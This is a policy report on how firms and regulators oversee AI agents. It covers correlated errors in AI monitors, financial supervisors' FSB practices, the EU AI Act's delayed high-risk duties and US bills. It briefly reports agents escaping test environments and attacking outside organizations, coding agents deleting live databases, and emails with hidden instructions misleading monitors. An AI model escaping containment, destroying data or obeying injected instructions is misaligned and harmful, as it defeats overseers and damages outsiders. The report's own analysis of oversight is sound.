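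Buying the monitor from a different company reduces this risk, but perhaps by less than buyers might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study measured answers to test questions, not judgments about another system's actions, and models have changed since. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a second model is an independent check. An attacker may also be able to mislead both models with the same email, if it contains hidden instructions and the monitor reads it too.

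The Financial Stability Board advises firms that, in testing, comparing two systems helps most when the second uses different data or a different method. The retailer could give its monitor the payment and delivery records without the agent's explanation, so that a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence the result. A program that uses simple arithmetic to check refunds against prices would differ even more from the agent. Because it doesn't interpret text, it can't misread the returns policy, though it also can't assess complaints.

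AI monitoring is therefore a good way to direct people's attention, as long as the retailer keeps some checks that don't depend on it. The most important is a random sample of unflagged refunds, which the retailer should have the reviewer check every hour, even in months when she finds nothing wrong with them. If she looked only at flagged refunds, she would never see the errors the monitor missed and couldn't estimate how many there were.

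## What financial supervisors ask of firms

Financial supervisors were among the first public authorities to ask firms how they control AI agents, because they can question the managers of banks and insurers at any time. A company outside finance can supervise its agents badly for years before an outsider checks.

### Why supervisors could move early

Financial supervisors can ask about AI agents without a law specific to them, because banks already have to manage their risks, keep important services running and control what they outsource, whatever technology they use. If a bank lets an agent refund disputed card payments, its supervisor can ask who approved the agent, how much it may refund and how the bank would stop it.

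Supervisors also worry about failures that spread beyond one firm. If a retailer's agents fail, its customers can shop elsewhere, but trouble at one large bank can delay other firms' payments or frighten depositors at other banks. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) identified four ways AI could threaten the financial system: dependence on a few outside providers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and weak models, data or governance. Insurance supervisors have another reason to question firms, since insurers may be covering other companies' agents without having priced the risk.

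In January 2026, Germany's financial supervisor issued guidance on technology risks from AI. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) wrote to the industry about AI in April, and in May the Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement on cyber resilience and frontier models, which are the most capable AI models. Letters and statements don't create new legal duties, so authorities can publish them much faster than rules.

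### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, Reuters, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks use technology developed in China, whether they use AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The reporters relied on unnamed sources, so the exact wording of the questions isn't public.

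These questions are hard for a bank to answer. It knows which AI products it has bought, but a supplier may have built its product on another company's model and may switch models later. To rule out Chinese technology, the bank has to ask every supplier, and some suppliers will have to ask their own suppliers.

A cyber defense agent needs broad access to be useful. If it can disconnect a server within seconds, it may contain an attack before any employee has read the alert. But if it makes a mistake, or an attacker misleads it, it may disconnect the server that processes payments. The best evidence a bank can offer that it can control autonomous systems is a timed drill in which its staff stopped one.

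The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The supervisors seem to have meant plans for restoring systems, since Anand and colleagues also mention costly investments in cyber recovery, though banks also use the term for plans to survive heavy financial losses. The supervisors feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. One person's fear is weak evidence about timing, but banks need recovery plans either way.

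Two incidents help explain the concern. In July, according to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

Suppose a bank's agent resolves 2,000 disputed card payments a day, and the company that supplies its model goes offline. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms plan to switch to another provider or do the work manually. If the bank has kept ten employees who can each handle 40 disputes a day, they will clear 400 a day, and the backlog will grow by 1,600 a day, reaching 11,200 after a week. Even if the agent then comes back and handles all the new disputes, the employees will need another 28 days to clear the backlog. Switching providers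 may not be easier, because the bank would have to test a different model before trusting it with payments, and other banks might be trying to move to the same provider.

Banks can test their plans against scenarios that the industry shares. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of British authorities and financial firms, added AI scenarios to its library in 2026. In one, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts to steal data and money. A bank in this position would have to find out which accounts belonged to real employees before it could restore its systems from a backup.

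### The 12 sound practices

The FSB has published the fullest international list of practices that supervisors hope to find. The FSB (2026) named Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, as leader of the work. The first four of the 12 practices concern the whole organization, and the other eight concern individual uses of AI. In the table below, the names are those DIGIT gives for the final version, the descriptions condense the draft, and the last column lists suggested tests for each practice.

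| Practice | What the firm does | What an examiner could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic direction and oversight | Fits its use of AI to its strategy and risk appetite | Minutes of a meeting where directors changed or refused a proposal |
| Governance and accountability | Defines who is responsible and keeps checkers independent of developers | The name of the person who answers for a particular agent |
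| AI risk management | Adds AI to its existing risk management and records each use | The inventory, to compare with a list of programs that have access |
| Organisational adaptability | Updates its skills and controls as AI changes | A control that the firm changed after an incident |
| Risk assessment | Rates each use before deployment and afterwards | A use whose rating went up, and what the firm did next |
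| Technology selection | Chooses a system that suits the task and its risks | The simpler system it rejected, and why |
| Data governance | Keeps the data that AI uses accurate, complete and secure | A list of everything the agent can read |
| Explainability and transparency | Understands how a system produces results, or adds other controls | The records behind one decision that a customer disputed |
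| Performance management | Tests the system and monitors it in use | Test results for the model version now running |
| Human oversight | Supervises in proportion to risk and autonomy | How often reviewers overrule the agent |
| Cyber and ICT security | Prepares for attacks on AI and attacks that use it | The results of an attempt to mislead the agent |
| Third-party risk management | Manages its dependence on suppliers | Suppliers' notices of changes, and a tested exit plan |

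The FSB calls its list of practices a menu. A large bank that uses AI in critical work may need all of them, while a small firm with low-risk uses may need only some. The practices are voluntary, and following them doesn't excuse a firm from complying with local law. But the FSB "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them.

Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises firms to compare their governance with the Financial Stability Board's list of practices, because the list is likely to influence supervisors. This is probably right, since many of the authorities that agreed on the list also employ examiners. The practices are voluntary, but an examiner can still ask a bank why it does less than they suggest.

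The practices don't fully cover what worried supervisors in October. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not develop them to address the risks of frontier models, though some would help. They mostly concern AI that a firm chooses to use, but a bank that uses no agents can still lose money to another party's agents.

### How the draft became the final version

The FSB lists more than 120 responses to its June draft, many of them from banks, insurers, trade associations and companies that sell technology or advice. Only a few came from groups that speak for consumers or the wider public.

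The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, welcomed the draft and praised the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026). Banks and their trade associations generally want adaptable principles and controls in proportion to risk, not a prescriptive checklist. They have some reason to fear checklists after their experience with the old US guidance on model risk management.

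The FSB's change of mind about "synthetic employees" is an even better argument for flexibility. If the suggestion had been a binding rule, banks would have rewritten their personnel procedures over the summer and had to reverse the changes in the autumn.

Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, feared that a voluntary list of practices would change very little. Its *Response to Consultation* warns that such a list may become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing", because the firms choosing from it have a commercial reason to move fast. The group wanted the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to describe the practices as a minimum and invite national authorities to turn them into expectations "with teeth".

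It proposed that a named senior person answer for the results of every high-risk use, even if the firm could not explain a particular decision. That person could not pass the responsibility to a supplier. Firms would have to justify letting an agent act fully on its own with customers' money. The amount of oversight an agent needs would depend on the risk of the use, not the size of the firm. Otherwise, a small lender with few staff could use proportionality as an excuse to run a dangerous agent with weak controls.

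Better Markets also noticed that nearly all the draft's case studies are success stories. One exception is a bank that postponed its new trading model after disappointing tests. The FSB could have included firms that withdrew an agent after an incident or dropped a supplier that disclosed too little. Those cases would be more useful to a bank deciding when to stop.

These demands are closer to the industry's position than they may seem. Better Markets wants a minimum that no firm can opt out of, but it supports flexible drafting that doesn't depend on a particular technology, rather than the checklist that banks fear. A minimum seems reasonable for agents that handle customers' money or decide who gets a loan, because customers bear part of the harm from a mistake and have no say in how carefully the firm tests the agent. When an agent summarizes internal documents, the firm bears most of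 the harm and can probably decide for itself how carefully to test it.

Certavixx Technologies, another respondent, said the draft describes controls without explaining how a board or supervisor could verify that they worked when a decision was made, or after the system changed. The company wanted firms to keep evidence for each practice and to repeat their checks whenever defined changes occur. Without these steps, a firm can adopt a policy that has no effect on what its agents do.

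DIGIT reports that the FSB's final version added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. According to the Express Tribune, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of the feedback, firms' growing interest in using agents, and the distinct risks agents pose. The critics therefore got stricter advice on agents, but national authorities still have to decide whether to enforce any of it.

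### Singapore, Britain and Australia

Singapore develops much of its guidance with the firms that will use it. In 2023 the Monetary Authority of Singapore brought banks, technology companies and consultants into Project MindForge. The group published a paper on generative AI that November and a toolkit on managing AI risk in March 2026. The authority also proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Breaking a guideline is not an offense, but how well a firm follows the guidelines can affect the authority's assessment of the firm's risk, so a firm that ignores them may face closer supervision.

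The FCA relies on rules it already has. Its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, applies whether an employee or an AI agent deals with the customer, and so does the regime that makes named executives answerable for parts of the business. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new rules. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes them as help for firms in applying the existing framework to AI. The examples, in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), come from its supervisory work, its contacts with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's help.

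Political pressure may have contributed to this. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that an earlier FCA review of AI in retail finance followed MPs' criticism of regulators.

APRA also uses binding standards that aren't specific to AI. Since July 2025, one of them has required banks, insurers and pension funds to manage operational risk, keep critical operations running through disruptions and control the risks from important suppliers. A bank whose dispute agent fails for a week because a supplier went offline could breach this standard, even though the standard doesn't mention agents. APRA gave firms its views on AI in a letter in April 2026, but the letter isn't binding.

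A bank that operates in all three countries could use the same controls in each, but it would face different consequences if they failed. In Britain, the regulator could fine the responsible executive personally. In Australia, APRA could act on a breach of the standard, and in Singapore a failure to follow guidelines would count against the bank in its risk assessment. The British examples of poor practice are probably the most helpful for a manager who wants to know what is unacceptable, because managers can recognize their own firm more easily in an example than in a principle. The examples will need frequent updates, though, and the FCA had already revised its page by December 1.

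### What an examiner would ask to see

Suppose an examiner visits the bank whose agent refunds disputed card payments. She might begin by comparing the bank's inventory with a list of every program that has access to the payment system. If the list contains 14 agents and the inventory only 11, the bank has to explain why three are missing from the inventory.

A supervisor could choose one refund herself and ask the bank to reconstruct how the AI agent handled it. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms record an agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the final result, including the agent's own assessment of whether it succeeded. The reasoning is the weakest part of this record because a model's explanation may not match what it did, so the payment system's log is better evidence.

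If the bank tested the agent in March and the supplier changed the model in June, the examiner will want to see what the bank did in between. Where suppliers disclose too little about such changes, the FSB suggests other protections, such as extra testing, restrictions to low-risk work and closer human oversight. A bank that receives no notice of changes and has added no protections can't show that its March test results are still valid.

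A supervisor might also ask a bank to stop its AI agent while she watches, in a test environment if a live stop would hurt customers. She may find that a well-written procedure names a manager who has left the bank, or that employees can stop the agent in two minutes but don't know which refunds it had half finished. She could discover either problem in an afternoon, and neither would appear in the bank's policy documents.

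Firms with simple controls may do better in an examination than firms with more advanced ones. In one Financial Stability Board (FSB) example, a firm has just begun using an agent for operational tasks. The firm checks a sample of the agent's work, has reviewers try to persuade it to exceed its limits, and bars it from all financial transactions until the firm has done more testing. An examiner could verify each of these measures quickly, but would have much more trouble with a bank that has given 200 agents access to payments and relies on a second AI system to monitor them.

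A wrong refund is one of the less serious ways a bank can fail an examination. Examiners expect some errors and mainly want to know whether the bank found them. It is worse if the bank's records don't match its systems, if managers each think another is responsible, or if the bank can't produce evidence that a control ever operated. A bank can also fail because its board never learned of problems its staff had recorded.

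Supervisors usually escalate in steps. The supervisor may first send the bank a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them. If the bank misses the deadline, or if the faults are serious, the supervisor may lower the bank's confidential rating, require a report from an outside expert, restrict new uses of AI or impose a fine. It has to base formal penalties on a binding rule or a general duty to run the bank safely, because a bank can't violate guidance that only offers options. Examination findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often examiners find faults in banks' use of AI agents. Other banks can't learn from those faults unless the supervisor publishes anonymous examples, as the FCA does.

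### Whether supervisors can keep up

Examiners don't have time to check every agent. Suppose a bank runs 400 agents, and three examiners each review two a day for ten working days. They will cover 60. If 20 agents have more access than their records show, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only two do, the chance falls to about 28%. Examiners can find out whether a bank's controls generally work, but they may well miss the agent that could do the most damage. They can improve their chances by choosing the agents with the most access to money, as long as the bank's records of that access are right.

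AI also makes documents less useful as evidence. A careful risk assessment used to take days to write, so it was a sign that the bank had thought about the risk. A language model can now produce 400 such assessments overnight. A supervisor may use another model to read them, and that model may miss the same risks as the first. Logs, access lists and live drills are harder to fake, so examiners have good reason to spend more of their time on them.

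The Cambridge survey found that many authorities have little experience of their own with AI. They can examine a bank's agents without running any themselves, but examiners who have never used an agent may not know what to ask to find its weaknesses. People who do know can usually earn more at a bank or an AI company.

Some authorities learn about AI systems by working with firms before deployment. The FCA's AI Lab includes a live testing program. Since 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has given banks computing power, technical support and supervisory guidance to try out generative AI. Britain's AI Consortium has collected information from firms and other experts since May 2025. These programs let supervisors see new systems early, but the firms that volunteer are probably more careful than average.

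Supervisors' data also goes out of date quickly. The Bank of England surveys firms every two years, and at the recent pace, the length of the tasks agents can complete would grow 64-fold between surveys. Better Markets asked the FSB to review its practices at least every 18 to 24 months, and also after large jumps in capability or serious incidents. Task length would grow at least 23-fold between the scheduled reviews, so the reviews prompted by jumps or incidents matter more. Supervisors could also ask large banks for an updated inventory every quarter, which would take little extra work for banks that already keep one in dedicated software.

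Inventories would also help with a problem that no single bank can see. Ten banks may each have a sensible plan to switch to a second model provider if their first one fails, without knowing that all ten have chosen the same second provider. A supervisor that collects the plans can notice this. Better Markets argues that practices for individual firms can't control risks that appear only when many firms behave alike, and wants supervisors to monitor the whole sector. It cites a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 that triggered about $19.3 billion in forced sales and wiped out about 1.6 million accounts within an hour. The argument doesn't depend on this example, which is better evidence of how fast automated selling can spread than of the dangers of AI, because trading platforms usually close losing positions automatically under fixed rules.

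Supervisors in some countries can also directly oversee technology companies designated as critical to the financial system, and include them in joint exercises with banks. This would be more efficient than asking 50 banks about the same model, because each may know little more than the supplier's published description.

Lenders and payment companies that aren't banks are harder for supervisors to reach. Better Markets argues that much of the fastest use of agents happens at these firms, often with very little supervision. It describes a lending platform that makes more than 90% of its loans without human involvement, and whose independent monitor found significant differences in approval rates between groups of applicants. A student lender paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that its AI model produced discriminatory results for Black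 and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general acted after the model had affected applicants, whereas a bank's examiner might have asked for the test results beforehand.

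## What general AI laws require and when

Companies outside finance rarely have an examiner who can ask for their test results, so their duties come mostly from laws that apply to every industry. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies anywhere if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the output. The Act classifies AI systems mainly by what they are for, with no category for agents, and attaches its most detailed duties to a list of "high-risk" uses.

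### What a company must do with a high-risk system

The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the large retailer buys an agent that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, which is a high-risk use, the agent's maker is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

The provider must build the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state". For the hiring agent, a safe state probably means that the retailer can tell which applicants the agent has already rejected.

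The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's own duties. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the agent's use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that unlawfully ranked women lower could cause one. The retailer must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

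None of these rules limits how long the retailer can take to detect an incident. The retailer must report immediately once it has identified the incident. If nobody notices for nine months that the agent is rejecting qualified women, the retailer can still report on time, but it may already have deleted the first three months of logs. A company that reviews its hiring results once a year should therefore keep logs for much longer than the minimum.

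*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, the decisions they may make, when they must step in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

The Act also mentions automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of it, but the deployer controls many of its causes. For example, even if the agent's maker puts a warning on the screen, the retailer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or 30 seconds for each applicant.

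Some deployers must also assess in advance whom the system could harm and how those people can complain, and send the results to the authorities. This duty applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, lenders that score consumers' credit, and life and health insurers. The retailer's hiring agent doesn't need this assessment. A company that breaks its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two.

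### Which agents are on the list

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its purpose. *High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarizes the second group, which covers specified uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, and access to essential services. The table shows how these uses apply to some agents a company might run.

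| Agent's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Assigns deliveries to couriers according to their past behavior | Yes | So is this kind of management of workers |
| Decides whether a person can have a loan | Yes | It evaluates creditworthiness |
| Decides whether a company can have a loan | Usually no | The entry covers only people |
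| Looks for card fraud | Usually no | The entry on credit excludes fraud detection |
| Pays refunds and answers customers | No | No entry covers ordinary shopping |
| Changes computer code | Usually no | It could be if it served as a safety component, for example in a power grid |

Small differences in a system's purpose can change whether it is high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that decides whether a person is eligible for preventive health screening is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to decide who gets the care first.

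A company can't take an agent off the high-risk list by having an employee approve its decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, so it doesn't affect the classification. Systems that do only minor or preparatory work, such as sorting documents, can qualify for an exception. But *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that listed systems that profile individuals never qualify. An agent that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them.

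General-purpose agents also pose a problem because one agent can do many jobs. Suppose the retailer buys an office assistant for writing emails, and a manager tells it to choose the ten best applicants from a folder. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That one instruction might therefore require the retailer to have technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment that the system complies. The original supplier normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, as many suppliers presumably will in their terms. A company can reduce this risk by denying its general agents access to personnel and applicant files.

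The list is a reasonable guide to where AI can damage somebody's life, but it poorly reflects where agents have caused trouble so far. The agents that deleted the PocketOS and Replit databases were writing code, and the Swedish television company lost an edited season. None of these uses is on the list. The retailer's refund agent isn't on it either, however much money it loses, although the Act's transparency rules apply to it. Since August 2, 2026, those rules have required new chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

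### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

The main high-risk duties should have begun on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before that deadline. These are the dates that matter most for agents:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and disclosure by new chatbots |
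| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The delay happened mainly because technical standards weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Act requires effective oversight and suitable accuracy, and the standards are supposed to define which tests are good enough. Without them, a company could spend heavily on compliance and still not know whether it had complied. The law firm CMS adds that official guidance was late and that countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

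These problems were real, but they were a stronger reason to delay the provider's duties than the deployer's. The retailer doesn't need a technical standard to name a competent overseer, keep logs or report an incident. The EU could have kept those duties on schedule, although the duty to follow the provider's instructions would have had little effect until providers had written them.

Digital rights groups opposed the wider package as a rollback of people's protections. The delay will also weaken protections after it ends, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers now have 16 more months to launch hiring agents that qualify for this exemption. An agent's model may change several times a year, which should end the exemption for many of them, but suppliers have a reason to call each change minor.

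If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the postponement. Waiting for better standards makes sense only if the standards, once ready, still fit the systems then in use. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal in November 2025 and the amendment took effect about eight months later, in July 2026. The EU can therefore change the Act fairly quickly, at least when companies want it to and a deadline is approaching.

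### The Commission and the companies that make the models

The EU did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly revenue.

The first cases came from the developers' own laboratories. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model from Anthropic reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the EU AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their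 models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It had also asked whether the agents broke into any EU-based organizations.

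The Act exempts research, and legal experts questioned in October whether it covers incidents that happened during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Both readings have merit. Researchers need to test for dangerous abilities, and a law that punished every bad result would discourage testing. But the three organizations that Claude attacked had not agreed to take part in a test. If the exemption covers harm to outsiders, the Act will be weakest when developers know least about what a model can do. The Commission could respect the exemption's purpose by investigating only how the companies contained the experiments.

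The 2026 amendment also affects who would investigate an accident at an ordinary company. The AI Office now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for some sectors such as finance. That would include Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If another company builds an agent on Anthropic's model, as Cursor did with the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, national authorities are normally responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model. After an accident, they would have to work out together whether the model or the software around it was at fault.

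### American states and Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its effective date. Other states have passed narrower laws, some of which apply to companies that merely use agents.

Under a Utah law from 2024, a company accused of breaking consumer protection law can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or performed the act. California has had a similar rule for civil lawsuits since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but can still dispute what caused the harm. If the retailer's agent promises refunds and then refuses to pay them, the retailer can't escape responsibility in either state by blaming the agent.

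Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and it bans uses that have a discriminatory effect. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, which is much harder to prove than a discriminatory effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and must first give companies 60 days to fix a violation. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many large companies to notify people, and often let them opt out, before using automated systems for important decisions such as hiring and lending.

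A separate group of state laws covers developers of the most advanced models. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes three state frameworks that impose similar duties on developers to publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Their maximum penalties range from $1 million to $3 million, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

A June 2026 bipartisan draft in Congress would have replaced some of these state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups objected. After the summer's incidents, lawmakers moved towards stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December. None would override stronger state laws, and each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department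 to run a system for evaluating advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent leaked the retailer's customer records because of a fault in its model, the customers might be able to sue the developer as well as the retailer.

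The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, a year after the EU's postponed duties for hiring and credit. Hashim and colleagues, who praise the bill, call this delay its biggest problem.

Congress may not act even that quickly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. All three proposals also concentrate on developers, so they would do little to make a company check its agent's permissions or detect payments to the wrong people.

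### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has issued more direct guidance for companies that use agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary framework for all industries. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

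The framework's advice doesn't depend on whether a use is on a list, so it would apply to both the retailer's refund agent and PocketOS's coding agent. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before actions the company can't reverse. A company that followed this advice would have had someone confirm the deletion of a live database.

Singapore could publish its framework quickly because it isn't binding. Companies can ignore it without penalty, although a court might later use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The EU has strong penalties, but they don't yet apply to high-risk systems and won't apply to most company agents even in 2028.

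### Whether existing law is enough

Some regulators and companies argue that AI agents don't require new legal duties because existing law already makes their owners responsible. Existing law was enough in the Air Canada case. The airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and made the airline compensate the customer under the ordinary rule that a business must take reasonable care not to mislead people. Britain's financial regulator also relies on existing rules, and the student lender in Massachusetts paid $2.5 million under laws that aren't specific to AI.

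General rules also don't go out of date when the technology changes. A duty not to mislead customers applies to AI agents just as it did to shop assistants and chatbots. The EU partly accepts this reasoning. The amended AI Act leaves machinery mostly to the laws on machinery, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes other changes that give companies more time and lighter duties.

Supporters of new duties reply that liability begins too late. If an agent hacked a hospital, a lawsuit could compensate the victims but couldn't undo the harm, and the damages might exceed what the developer could pay. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation, because neither the public nor lawmakers can see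 whether AI companies follow their own commitments (ARI, 2026).

Less dramatic harm is harder to address through lawsuits, partly because people must know about it before they can sue. A customer who loses $80 has little reason to hire a lawyer, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her last. Even a company may be unable to show whether its loss came from the model, the agent built on it or its own settings. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, address part of this problem. They treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect if a company withholds evidence. But they compensate only individuals, so a business in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts.

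Existing law is probably enough to decide who pays when an agent makes an ordinary, visible mistake, but it does much less to ensure that somebody notices the mistake or keeps the records needed to prove it. Requiring companies to keep logs, report serious incidents and tell people about automated decisions would make that law work better, and would cost them far less than getting an agent licensed. The case for approval in advance is strongest for the most capable models, because one failure could harm many people who never chose to deal with the developer.

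### Shortening the public response

A legislature can save time by letting an authority act without waiting for the law to change. The Commission can already add new uses to the AI Act's high-risk list without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, so it couldn't add refund agents or most coding agents. Letting it add new areas, subject to a veto by the Parliament and member states, would remove a delay of years.

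Emergency powers are faster and riskier. In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026), and the SAFE AI Act includes a similar power. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model. If an order took the retailer's model offline for a week and it had no replacement, about 100,000 customers would be waiting for refund decisions. To limit the damage, an authority could first restrict the dangerous ability, such as unsupervised access to the internet, and shut the model down only if that failed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted and promises due process, which should include a quick appeal.

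An authority can't use these powers well if it doesn't know what is going wrong. The public learned what happened at PocketOS because its founder wrote about it. When the EU's high-risk duties begin, providers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the gravest ones. California gives developers of advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines give a legal department little time, but an agent can do a lot of damage before they pass. If a faulty model update made 50 retailers start overpaying refunds on the same Friday evening, reports filed two weeks later would come too late to prevent that weekend's losses.

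EU cybersecurity law offers a better model. It requires many important companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and to explain the details later. A first report on an agent could name the model, the harmful action and when it was detected, and an authority could warn other users the same day. Companies would report more if they knew that an honest early report wouldn't automatically lead to a fine. The reporting duty should also cover near misses and agents outside the high-risk list, with a threshold high enough to exclude minor errors such as a wrong refund.

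Outside assessors could learn about some problems before there is an incident to report. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. Leading developers have made voluntary commitments to openness, but the groups behind the September letter object that the companies decide how far these commitments go. The White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so this form of oversight may arrive well before any of the three bills.

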